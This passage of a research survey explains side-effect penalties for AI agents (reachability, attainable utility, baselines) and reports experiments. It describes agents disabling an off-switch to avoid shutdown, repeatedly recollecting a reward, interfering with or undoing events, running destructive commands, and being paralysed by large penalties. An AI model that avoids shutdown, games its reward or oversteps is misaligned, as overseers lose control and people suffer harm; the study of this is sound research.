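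The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a prediction of what will happen if the agent does nothing from now on. The designer runs one rollout from the actual state and another from the baseline state, then compares them. In the cat and vase example, the rollout from the actual state ends with a whole vase and the one from the baseline state ends with a broken vase, so this method gives moving the vase a deviation of 1 and penalizes it once.

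Turner and colleagues calculate how much this can change the size of a penalty, using an example in which an off-switch will shut the agent down after two steps unless the agent disables it first. An auxiliary reward, separate from the task, gives the agent 1 for every step on which it is still running. The attainable utility of an auxiliary reward is the greatest expected return the agent could get from its current state if it pursued that reward instead of its task.

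If the agent disables the switch at once, it can collect 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, which Turner and colleagues value at γ/(1 − γ). The penalty for disabling the switch is the difference between these values, which is only 1. (The agent is still running during the step it waits. Counting that step's reward would make the two values equal and the penalty 0, so the problem is, if anything, worse than their figure suggests.) With γ = 0.996, the value in their experiments, the penalty would be 1/(1 − γ) = 250 if the comparison were with an agent that has shut down.

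The one-step comparison gives such a small penalty because the Q-value of doing nothing assumes that the agent acts as well as possible from the next step on. In a rollout, the agent instead keeps doing nothing. Its attainable utility is 250 after "disable, then nothing", because it is running, and 0 after "nothing, then nothing", because it is off, so the penalty becomes 250.

Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later step, the ninth in their experiments, and so miss any effect that appears after it. Krakovna and colleagues average over all later steps:

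RV(s) = (1 − γ) · [V(s₀) + γ·V(s₁) + γ²·V(s₂) + …]

Here s₀ is s, sₖ is the state after k further no-ops, and V is whatever value the deviation measure compares. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. In the off-switch case, V is 250 at every step after the agent disables the switch, so the average is 250. After a no-op, the agent can still disable the switch for one more step, so V is 250 for that step and 0 from then on. The average is then 0.004 × 250 = 1, and the penalty is the difference between the two averages, 249.

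### Comparing coarse descriptions of the world

Armstrong and Levinstein note that any action changes the positions of countless atoms, almost none of which matter, so their measure tracks only a list of chosen variables. They want millions or billions of these, as varied as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, so that an AI could not gain much power without disturbing some of them. The list has to leave out variables tied too closely to the AI. For example, it could include a whole county's electricity consumption but not the AI's own, which would reveal whether the AI was on.

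Two worlds count as the same if every variable on the list has the same value in both. As described earlier, the penalty is the largest gap between the AI's probability estimates for any combination of values V_w with the AI on (X) and off (¬X):

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

The measure uses probabilities because chaotic effects would otherwise dominate it. If an AI makes breakfast for a fickle voter, the choice of food might decide a close election. But the AI could not have predicted this, so the probabilities barely change and the penalty stays low.

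Suppose the list contains only the vase and a hall lamp. Without the robot, the vase has a 10% chance of breaking, and the lamp is equally likely to be on or off. The two combinations with the vase whole then have probability 0.45 each, and the two with it broken have 0.05 each. If the robot is certain to break the vase, these probabilities become 0 and 0.5. Every gap is 0.45, so R = 0.45. If the list also includes ten more variables, each as random as a coin toss and unaffected by the robot, each combination splits into 1,024, and R falls to about 0.0004 for the same damage. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of the maximum could also work. One such version, half the sum of all the gaps, is 0.9 with either list.

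Naiff and Goel's restatement of the measure also removes the conflict with the independence axiom described earlier, in which a robot escaped the penalty by tossing a coin to set the lamp. They take the largest difference between the actual and baseline variables in each possible case, then average over the cases. If the lamp would otherwise be on or off with equal chance, the penalty is one half whether the robot turns it on, turns it off, or tosses an independent coin. The penalty for a lottery is now the average of the penalties for its results, as expected utility requires.

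Armstrong and Levinstein also suggested replacing the list of variables with a large set of utility functions and checking that the AI's presence makes little difference to the expected value of any of them. Later work developed this idea into measures of what the agent could still achieve.

### Counting the states an agent can still reach

The simplest of these measures is unreachability, which is high when the agent cannot easily get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

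reach(x, y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y. With γ = 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ = 1, reachability is simply the greatest probability of ever getting there. The unreachability measure is d(s, b) = 1 − reach(s, b).

Any change the agent cannot undo gives the maximum deviation of 1, whether it has broken one vase or a hundred. If the task requires one irreversible step, such as breaking an egg, the agent incurs no further penalty for smashing a vase too.

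Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which looks at every state instead of only the baseline:

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

|S| is the number of states. For each state x, the designer computes how easily the agent could reach x from the baseline and how easily it can reach x now, records any loss, and averages the losses. In their experiments the agent learned these figures from experience. It began by treating every state as unreachable from every other, and revised the estimates after each move it observed. Because the exact measure needs a figure for every pair of states, it is practical only in very small environments.

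The penalty now grows with the damage, but not in proportion. Suppose a state consists only of which vases are whole, the robot can break any vase but mend none, and γ = 1. From a room of whole vases, the robot can reach every combination of whole and broken vases. Once it breaks a vase, it can no longer reach the half of the combinations in which that vase is whole, so the deviation is 1/2. Breaking a second vase adds 1/4, a third adds 1/8, and a tenth adds less than 1/1000.

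The penalty for breaking k vases is 1 − (1/2)ᵏ, so the amount each vase adds depends on how many others the robot has already broken. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, and suitable weights can remove this dependence. If only the states with exactly one whole vase count, for example, the robot loses access to "only vase 3 is whole" exactly when it breaks vase 3, so breaking each vase adds its own fixed penalty.

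Relative reachability ignores gains because of the function max(…, 0). Replacing it with the absolute value would penalize the agent for making states easier to reach as well as harder. Krakovna and colleagues treat this as another separate choice within a general family, the value-difference measures:

d(s, b) = Σₓ wₓ · f(Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s))

Each x is a source of value, Vₓ is how much of that value the agent can get from a given state, wₓ is the weight on x, and f determines whether gains count. In relative reachability, the sources are the states themselves.

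### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replaced states with auxiliary reward functions. They were concerned that the designer may write the wrong task reward and want to correct it later, which is futile if the agent has already destroyed what the correct reward depends on. Because nobody has written down the correct reward, nobody can check directly whether the agent can still pursue it. They therefore proposed preserving the agent's ability to pursue many other rewards, because they hypothesized that an action that damages one ability usually damages others. For example, breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase.

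For auxiliary rewards R₁, …, Rₙ with Q-values Q₁, …, Qₙ, the method computes:

- PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|
- SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, no-op)
- the agent's reward = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

The baseline is stepwise inaction, since each action is compared with the no-op in the same state. In the basic version, the agent updates its Q-value estimates for every auxiliary reward and for the penalized reward after each move. Turner and colleagues proved that these estimates converge. Their experiments used 30 auxiliary rewards, which assigned each state a random number between 0 and 1.

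PENALTY counts gains in the agent's abilities as well as losses, which seems odd because nobody minds if the agent becomes better at the correct task. Turner and colleagues defend this with the example of an agent that expects to be shut down. Hiding would let it keep abilities it would otherwise lose, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. Krakovna and colleagues reply that penalizing all changes also makes it harder for the agent to bring about improvements that people want.

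Random rewards over every state become impractical when there are billions of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a single auxiliary reward for a video game with that many states. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each view of the game into one number, which then served as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning the Q-values for that reward before training on the task with the penalty.

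### Two measures, one environment

The measures can give different results even in an environment with four states. Suppose a robot with a nearly empty battery stands between a charger and a vase (Low). If the robot waits, its battery runs flat and it can do nothing more (Flat). If it plugs itself in, it can stay charged indefinitely (Charged) or return to Low by running the battery down. From Low, it can also use its last power to knock the vase over, which leaves the vase broken and the battery flat for good (Broken).

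The stepwise baseline is Flat, because that is what follows from waiting. With γ = 0.9, the reachability of each state is as follows.

| From | Low | Charged | Flat | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (the baseline) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Charged | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Broken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the robot plugs itself in, the only loss is that Flat is now two steps away, so relative reachability is (1 − 0.81)/4 = 0.0475. If it knocks the vase over, it can never reach Flat, so relative reachability is 1/4 = 0.25. If gains count as well, plugging in changes all four reachability values and the penalty is (0.9 + 1 + 0.19 + 0.81)/4 = 0.725, while knocking the vase over changes two and the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5.

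Two auxiliary rewards can illustrate attainable utility. One gives 1 for each step when the battery has some charge, and the other gives 1 for each step when the vase is whole. Each Q-value is the current step's reward, which is 1 in both cases, plus 0.9 times the best return available from the next state. That return is 10 if the reward can continue forever and 0 if it has stopped for good.

| Action in Low | Q for charge | Q for a whole vase | PENALTY |
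|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Plugs itself in | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Knocks the vase over | 1 | 1 | 9 |

SCALE is 1 + 10 = 11, so both actions receive a penalty of 9/11, or about 0.82. Relative reachability penalizes breaking the vase more than five times as much as plugging in, attainable utility penalizes them equally, and relative reachability with gains included penalizes plugging in more. Changing λ cannot remove this disagreement, because λ multiplies the penalties for both actions by the same number.

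Whether the robot should be penalized for plugging itself in depends on why the battery is running down. A penalty makes sense if the owner meant the robot to stop for the night, because plugging in defeats that purpose. If nobody noticed that the battery was low, the penalty only hinders the robot. The two cases have the same four states and transitions, so neither measure can distinguish them.

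### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derived a similar measure from a reason why side effects matter, namely that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. Instead of subtracting a penalty, they add a reward for being able to do the next task:

r(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

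F(i) is the probability that the next task is i. In the paper, each task is to reach a particular state, and every state is equally likely. Vᵢ(s) is the reachability of that state from s, and β plays the same role as λ. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise, because the paper interprets γ as the chance that the current task continues for another step. In practice, the agent estimates the sum from a sample of tasks. The paper's experiments used ten.

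On its own, this reward gives the agent an incentive to keep every option open, including options that would have closed if the agent had done nothing. Suppose there is food on a table, and someone will eat it at the next step unless the agent takes it away. The two states are "food" and "eaten", each is equally likely to be the goal of the next task, and γ = 0.9. If the agent does nothing, it can do only the task whose goal is "eaten", and its extra reward after the first state adds up to 0.45β. If it keeps the food from the person forever, it can do either task, and the total is 0.855β.

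A baseline policy, such as doing nothing, removes this incentive. The designer runs the baseline policy from the start for as many steps as the agent has taken, which gives a reference state b. Two imaginary agents then set out for the goal of the next task, one from the actual state s and one from b. Whichever arrives first waits, and the reward comes only when both are there:

Vᵢ(s, b) = E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(b))]

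Nᵢ is the number of steps each agent needs. In the example, the reference agent can never get back to "food", so keeping the food earns nothing for that task and delays the other. The robot now gets 0.405β for taking the food, less than the 0.45β it gets for doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues proved that if the environment involves no chance, no policy earns more of this extra reward than the baseline policy.

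In a deterministic environment, γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(b)) is the smaller of the reachabilities from s and b. Subtracting it from the reachability from b gives the loss that relative reachability counts, so the two methods create the same incentives when they use the same baseline. The food example also shows that relative reachability's 1/|S| is a choice to treat every state as an equally likely goal. A designer who knows which tasks are likely can change F, which changes how much each loss counts.

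### Scaling the penalty and choosing λ

Doubling an auxiliary reward does not change which actions are best for it, so its size is arbitrary, as with any utility function. But doubling all the auxiliary rewards doubles PENALTY, so λ would have to halve to compensate. Dividing PENALTY by SCALE removes this problem because SCALE doubles too. In the battery example, doubling both rewards gives 18/22, which equals the original 9/11.

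Adding a constant to the auxiliary rewards changes the scaled penalty. If both auxiliary rewards are 1 higher on every step, each Q-value rises by 10 and SCALE rises from 11 to 31. Both penalties then fall from 0.82 to 0.29, although the auxiliary rewards represent the same preferences as before. Turner and colleagues offer the alternative of dividing by the PENALTY of a mild reference action instead of SCALE. This avoids the problem because PENALTY depends only on differences between Q-values, where the constant cancels out.

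Neither method helps if only one auxiliary reward changes size. Doubling the reward for charge gives penalties of 18/12 = 1.5 for plugging in and 9/12 = 0.75 for breaking the vase, so the penalties are no longer equal and plugging in is penalized twice as much. The designer still has to decide how much weight to give each auxiliary reward. Similarly, Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify how to weight different people's utilities when adding them up.

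Dividing by SCALE also makes the penalty for the same damage vary from state to state. Suppose there are three vases, with one auxiliary reward for keeping each vase whole, and γ is close to 1. The penalty for breaking the first vase is about 1/3, because the agent loses one of the three abilities that make up SCALE. The penalty is about 1/2 for the second vase and about 1 for the third. It therefore rises with each vase, whereas under relative reachability it fell from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8. Turner and colleagues left out SCALE in their 2020 version and averaged over the auxiliary rewards, which makes the penalty the same for all three vases.

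Measures that compare states directly also need common units. In *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025), an agent learns to control chosen variables and is penalized for how far all the others are from their starting values. The weight on a variable that runs from 0 to k is λ/k, so changing any one variable adds at most λ to the penalty. This weighting treats the full range of each variable as equally important.

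The value of λ also depends on the units of the task reward. Turner and colleagues showed in 2019 that multiplying both the task reward and λ by c leaves the best policy unchanged. In their experiments, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any of the auxiliary rewards. PENALTY therefore equalled SCALE, and reaching the goal was worth 1 − λ. Any λ above 1 kept the agent from finishing, and their default was 0.67.

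Armstrong and Levinstein considered starting with a penalty weight so large that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI does something useful. They warned that this may not be safe, because nobody knows how wide the range of safe and useful weights is. After a million small reductions with no effect, the next could skip that range and lead to dangerous behaviour.

Researchers have chosen the penalty's weight, λ, in different ways. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a measure of the designer's true preferences, which the agent could not observe. A designer who had such a measure outside a test could use it as the reward. In 2020 they used the largest weight that still let the agent complete the task, which requires only the task reward. But that weight depends on the size of the task reward, not on how much anyone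 minds the damage. If the reward for delivery is 10 and every route breaks the vase, the rule sets λ just under 10 and the robot breaks the vase, however much its owner values it.

The weight λ can also change over time. In their 2020 experiments, Turner and colleagues gradually raised λ from 0.001 to 0.1 during training. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents and adjusts λ during use, raising it after observed losses and lowering it after safe actions.

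## What goes wrong when agents are given these penalties?

Raising λ makes an agent try harder to lower its penalty, but does not fix a penalty that measures the wrong thing. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers built small simulated worlds to test what bad behaviour different baselines and deviation measures lead to. Most were gridworlds, in which an agent moves between the squares of a grid.

### Interference

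With the starting-state baseline, an agent can lower its penalty by stopping events it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested for this in a gridworld version of a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish moves one square along the belt after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats it when it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and the trip takes the same number of steps whether or not it pushes the dish off the belt.

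Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes and was scored from 0 for the undesired behaviour to 1 for the best possible behaviour. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, since it had no reason to touch the sushi and usually left it alone. Agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored 0 when the penalty used the starting-state baseline, and close to 1 when it used either inaction baseline.

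The unreachability penalty passed this test even with the starting-state baseline, but only because the agent can never restore the restaurant's original arrangement. Its deviation is therefore always 1, so the penalty does not affect its choices. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Krakovna called this an artefact of the gridworld. Her larger worry about interference is that an agent might try to control its surroundings to keep them stable, and so prevent people from making changes.

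### Offsetting

The inaction baseline removes the incentive to interfere but creates an incentive to offset. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a vase travels along a belt and breaks at the end unless the agent takes it off. The agent gets a single reward of 50 for taking it off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The agent offsets if it collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

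Whether an agent puts the vase back after saving it depends on the deviation measure. If reachability is discounted, saving the vase gives a small penalty, because the state with a broken vase is now a few steps further away. This penalty was enough to make the agents with reachability penalties put the vase back, since they lost no reward by doing so. Without discounting, the agent loses no options by saving the vase, since it can still break it later, so a measure that counts only losses gives no penalty to offset. A measure that also counts gains does penalize saving the vase, because an agent with a whole vase has more options than one with a broken vase.

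A third gridworld was used to test for the flaw in unreachability described earlier, that one broken vase counts as much as a hundred. A box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again, while a slightly longer path leaves it movable. Either way, the agent ends up on the far side of the box and can't restore the exact starting arrangement. Both paths therefore get the maximum unreachability penalty, and the agent took the shorter one.

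| Baseline | Deviation measure | Leaves the sushi | Keeps the vase off the belt | Keeps the box out of the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Starting state | Relative reachability, attainable utility | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inaction | Unreachability | Yes | Only without discounting | No |
| Inaction | Relative reachability | Yes | Only without discounting and counting only losses | Yes |
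| Inaction | Attainable utility | Yes | Sometimes, if only losses count | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability, attainable utility | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The failures in this table are stronger evidence than the passes. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights and kept the best-scoring one, so an agent that scored 0 did no better with any of the others. A pass shows only that at least one weight works, and a designer who cannot measure the score outside a test might not find that weight.

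### Delayed effects

The stepwise inaction baseline passed all three tests when combined with a suitable measure and the inaction rollouts it needs to register delayed harm. Turner and colleagues tested agents with and without rollouts in five gridworlds. In four, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. Depending on the world, it should avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling an off-switch, or blocking a pallet moving towards someone. In the fifth, it should rescue a vase from a belt and not put it back. A hidden score subtracts 2 if the agent causes the side effect.

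The off-switch world is unusual because the agent cannot reach the goal without disabling the switch. The best behaviour is to leave the task unfinished and be shut down.

| Agent | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline, with rollouts | None |
| The same, without rollouts | Off-switch |
| The same, with rollouts but counting only losses | Off-switch |
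| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Off-switch, pallet |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | Vase |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Off-switch, vase |

The agent without rollouts disabled the switch because, as calculated earlier, the penalty for doing so is very small when only one step is compared. It left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, but because of that high weight, it never reached the goal in the other worlds. The agents that counted only losses disabled the switch because avoiding shutdown doesn't reduce any of an agent's abilities, as in the earlier example of hiding.

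Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent side effects in the crate world. Turner and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that damaging one ability usually damages others. But each state includes the crate's position, so any random reward over states depends on where the crate ends up, which makes the result less surprising. In a large environment, a few random rewards might not depend on what someone wants to protect.

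Krakovna and colleagues also trained agents in the off-switch world, though not with the stepwise baseline. Their results with the inaction baseline agree with those of Turner and colleagues. The agent disabled the switch when the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty counted only losses, but not when it also counted gains. The results differ for the starting-state baseline. Attainable utility failed with that baseline in Turner and colleagues' experiment, but every penalty passed with it in Krakovna and colleagues' experiment. Krakovna and colleagues add that their result for the inaction baseline does not hold in a different gridworld, where interrupting the agent leaves it stuck instead of ending the episode. Small details of a gridworld or a training method can evidently affect whether a penalty passes.

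### Why repairing one failure brings back another

Krakovna first concluded from these tests that the stepwise baseline was the best choice. She later changed her mind and, posting as Vika (2020), argued in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that offsetting is sometimes what the agent should do.

Suppose a robot must open the front door to go to a shop. Once the door is open, the stepwise baseline includes the open door and whatever the wind or a burglar may do next, so the robot isn't penalized for leaving it open. Rollouts don't solve this. They penalize the robot for that future damage when it opens the door, but the penalty is the same whether or not it then closes the door. If the measure also counts gains, closing the door incurs a further penalty.

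Her other example is a car that keeps moving at a constant speed once the agent has accelerated. The car is heading toward a red light and a pedestrian crossing the road. The deviation is 1 if the pedestrian is hit in exactly one of the two rollouts, and 0 otherwise.

| Baseline | Agent runs the light | Agent brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | λ on accelerating, 0 afterwards | λ on accelerating, then 0 or λ on braking |
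| Inaction since the start | λ at every step after the collision | 0 |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent has already incurred the penalty for the collision by the time it sees the light. Doing nothing would now hit the pedestrian, so hitting the pedestrian adds no penalty. Braking also adds no penalty if only losses count, but it adds λ if gains count too. Since running the light gets the car to its destination sooner, the agent runs it. With the older inaction baseline, the penalty compares the outcome with one in which the car never moved, so the agent has a reason to brake.

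Braking is a form of offsetting because it cancels the agent's own acceleration. The stepwise baseline cannot both discourage the agent from putting the vase back on the belt and encourage it to brake, because it ignores the history that would justify either. The tasks differ in that an unbroken vase is the purpose of the rescue, whereas an open door or a moving car is only a means of getting somewhere. The starting-state baseline would encourage the robot to shut the door, but it would also encourage it to take people's sushi.

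Krakovna proposes returning to the inaction baseline and using the task reward to prevent the bad kind of offsetting. The agent would get a reward of 1 at every step on which the vase is whole, instead of a single reward for taking it off the belt. If the penalty for deviating from the baseline is less than 1 per step, the agent would lose more reward by putting the vase back than it would avoid in penalties. She told AXRP that the original reward was badly designed anyway. In the first version of that gridworld, the agent repeatedly pushed the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward again. She then changed the layout so that the agent could not catch up with a vase it had put back.

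Lindner and colleagues object to this proposal on three grounds. First, a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also be large enough to make it accept harm that comes with the finished task. Second, many tasks have no point of completion and give rewards along the way instead. Third, an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a new reason to avoid being switched off, which is the behaviour the off-switch test was designed to detect.

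Such a reward is also hard to write. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, gave the example of an AI that finds a cure for cancer. The point of the cure is to let people live longer and do things they otherwise couldn't, and a designer can hardly list all those consequences as rewarded states. Krakovna agreed that this was hard and had no good answer.

Vika's post describes a compromise in which the inaction baseline restarts whenever the agent receives a task reward. The baseline then includes the rescued vase, but it doesn't include the open door while the robot is still on its way to the shop. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements. If the designer also gives small rewards for progress, the baseline resets too early. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal model of the environment to protect the effects of reaching the goal, while allowing the agent to undo everything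 else. This requires a causal model and, again, a distinct goal.

Even without offsetting, the inaction baseline becomes harder to justify as time passes. After an agent has worked for a year, its surroundings may have little in common with a world in which it had done nothing. The designer must also keep track of how long the agent has been running.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Both inaction baselines rest on the assumption that doing nothing is a harmless default. That may be true for a cleaning robot, but an agent driving on a motorway will probably crash if it stops steering. With the stepwise baseline, the agent's action at every step is compared with this probable crash. The older inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over from a human driver, because the car is already moving in the starting state.

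Measuring side effects against what would happen if the agent did nothing can distort the penalty in two ways. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. The agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) describes the second problem, in which the agent concludes that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive action. Which problem dominates depends on how the penalty measures deviation. If it counts only losses, the agent incurs no penalty for avoiding the crash or for spilling the coffee. If it also counts gains, the agent incurs a penalty for staying on the road.

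A designer could use a safer default than doing nothing, such as following the road. But someone has to define that default for each task, and a general penalty was attractive because it would work for many tasks. In the discussion below Vika's post, Turner suggested training a simpler agent to supply the default behaviour.

Rollouts have a related weakness, because they are computed as if the agent does nothing after its current action. A robot that jumps therefore receives a penalty for the fall, even if it could land safely. Lindner and colleagues propose rollouts in which the agent continues to follow its current policy. The penalty for an action would then depend on what the agent plans to do later.

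### Paralysis

A large enough λ keeps the agent from acting, while a small one lets side effects return. Lindner and colleagues explain why some environments may have no useful weight in between. In a chaotic environment, even a small movement eventually changes the weather, so ordinary actions produce a large deviation from either inaction baseline. The measure can't distinguish this harmless chaos from real damage, so a λ low enough to let the agent move may be too low to prevent that damage.

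Paralysis is worst when the environment is sensitive to actions that most tasks require, such as moving. It matters less if only rare actions, such as firing a weapon, have unpredictable effects, since an agent can usually avoid those actions. Better prediction makes paralysis more likely, because the agent foresees more consequences that count toward the penalty.

Comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein proposed, should help with the chaos, but in 2021 Lindner and colleagues knew of no working method for doing this. The proposal also leaves open what to do about an agent that can predict the chaos. On AXRP, Krakovna gave the example of an agent that serves Charlie apricots instead of biscuits so that he will vote a certain way. If the penalty ignores such effects, an agent could use them to change the world on purpose, but if it counts them all, almost any choice of breakfast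 may incur a penalty. She tentatively suggested that rewarding agents for behaviour people can understand would discourage such schemes.

### The trade-off in SafeLife

SafeLife is a more demanding test than the gridworlds above. Patterns of living cells grow and die on a 26-by-26 grid by the rules of Conway's Game of Life. Each cell's fate depends on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. The agent earns 3 points for each living cell it adds in a marked area and 1 point for each unwanted red cell it removes. Green patterns have no effect on the reward, but many are fragile, and a careless agent destroys them. Some levels also contain "spawners", which create yellow cells at random.

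To measure side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley let the world run for 1,000 steps after the agent finished and compared the average position of each type of cell with a run in which the agent never acted. They used this measure only for testing. During training, they penalized the agent by λ for each cell that differed from its starting state, excluding the agent and its goals. They chose this penalty partly because it did not require simulating the environment, but expected it to do badly where things changed by themselves.

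The table gives averages over 100 levels, each played ten times. Task performance and side effects are both fractions of the maximum possible.

| λ | Adding cells, no spawners: task / green damage | Removing cells, no spawners: task / green damage | Removing cells, with spawners: task / green damage / yellow change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.76 / 0.27 | 0.76 / 0.28 / 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 / 0.33 | 0.70 / 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.23 / 0.91 |
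| 1.0 | 0.42 / 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.19 | 0.29 / 0.10 / 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.12 | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.11 |
| 2.0 | 0.27 / 0.13 | 0.53 / 0.10 | not reported |

Without spawners, a moderate penalty was useful. When the agent had to add cells, a λ of 1 reduced green damage by 40% and task performance by about an eighth. Raising λ to 1.5 reduced the damage further but almost halved performance compared with no penalty, and most episodes ran to the limit of about 1,000 steps. Results varied widely between levels, with standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.2 for most of these figures, so small differences mean little.

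With spawners, the starting-state baseline caused large-scale interference. The yellow measure is about 0.1 even if the agent touches nothing, because two random runs never match exactly. At λ = 0.5 it rose to 0.91 because the agent destroyed new yellow cells to return the grid to its starting state. At λ = 1.5 the agent did almost nothing, useful or harmful. In a separate test where the agent only had to find the exit, λ = 0.1 cut its success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing green damage.

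Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli also used the video game SafeLife in 2020, to test an attainable-utility penalty with a single learned auxiliary reward. Their penalty compares each action with doing nothing, so it does not give the agent the same reason to destroy new growth. On AXRP, Krakovna called the results encouraging and said that SafeLife was the most complex environment in which anyone had tested an impact measure so far. She wanted to see whether an agent would still walk around a vase in a realistic simulated room, where it could see only part of its surroundings.

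### Language-model agents

Researchers have since turned to agents built on language models, which act by running commands or making phone calls. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) studied rules that don't affect whether a task succeeds, such as checking a precondition before acting or not repeating a request that someone has just refused. Agents trained only on success at simulated administration and customer-service tasks broke such rules in nearly every episode. As in the example of the robot and the vase, the reward gave the agents no reason to follow the rules.

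Li and Shi also trained a small language model on TerminalBench, a set of tasks in which an agent types commands into a real computer system. A program checked every command and subtracted a penalty for destructive ones, such as deleting a database.

| | Trained on success only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

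Violations fell by more than four-fifths, and not because the agent became passive. The difference in completed tasks was within the variation between training runs. However, both agents failed about nine times in ten, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a capable agent could keep its success rate under the penalty. Li and Shi acknowledge this limitation.

The penalty is also much narrower than the impact measures discussed so far. It applies only to forbidden actions that people listed by hand, so it needs no baseline and creates no incentive to restore one, but it does not penalize harmful actions they left out. The attainable-utility penalty that Overman and Bayati applied to language-model agents in 2026 is closer to the original idea.

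Agents that Li and Shi trained on the penalty alone, without a reward for success, were also paralysed and completed no tasks in any training run. On the simulated tasks, adding the penalty to the success reward did not reliably produce agents that both succeeded and behaved well. Agents did both consistently only when they also received credit for following the rules, saw a few examples of correct behaviour, and had the extra rewards and penalties faded out towards the end of training.

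### Can a useful penalty ignore human values?

The general measures count how much an agent changes, or how many options it loses, whether or not anyone minds. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant and incurs a penalty of λ for each kilogram of waste. Suppose that, for the same output, one reaction releases 1 kg of poison and another releases 3 kg of oxygen. The penalties are λ and 3λ, so the AI chooses the poison at any positive λ, unless λ is so high that the AI shuts the plant down. If the AI found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, a penalty on all change would discourage that too.

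On AXRP, Krakovna recalled a similar example from Stuart Armstrong, in which an agent may knock a bucket of water into a swimming pool as it passes. Probably nobody cares about the spill unless the water is special in some way. She also recalled Rohin Shah's more general claim that an impact measure cannot be both useful and independent of human values, and said she "pretty much" agreed, though she was unsure how much she liked the bucket example.

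A measure based on options can handle the bucket example only if its description of the world distinguishes special water from ordinary water. The agent can refill a bucket with ordinary water, but it cannot separate special water from the pool, so only the second spill removes options for good. If the description treats all water alike, both spills count as reversible, and if it tracks every molecule, neither does. Choosing the right level of detail requires knowing what people care about. Krakovna's rule is that the description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference that matters to people.

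The examples show that a penalty without this information will sometimes be wrong. Such a penalty must treat two situations alike if they have the same states and transitions, even when people want different behaviour in each, as in the earlier case of the robot with a nearly empty battery. This conclusion is weaker than Shah's claim. A penalty that is sometimes wrong could still be useful where most large changes are harmful. Amodei and colleagues expected this to be true of rooms that people have already arranged to suit themselves.

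Krakovna's main reply is that designers can build human values into an impact measure, through the description of the world or the weights on different options. One objection is that an AI that has to learn what people value anyway might as well learn the whole reward and do without a penalty. She was unsure how to answer this, but suggested that a separate term for low impact would make the reward easier for people to inspect and understand.

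People also disagree about how much information about values a penalty needs. In the comments on Krakovna's post, Armstrong argued that the red-light example shows that a penalty needs some, because killing a pedestrian is bad while startling a pigeon into flight is fine. Krakovna replied that a measure of options already distinguishes the two, since a death eliminates many more options. In the same comments, Koen Holtman asked how such a measure could rank running over one person, some number of pigeons and some number of cats, given that people have quite particular views about this. Krakovna accepted that designers probably cannot avoid using information about values altogether, but thought that an AI might learn much of it by observing how people have arranged the world.

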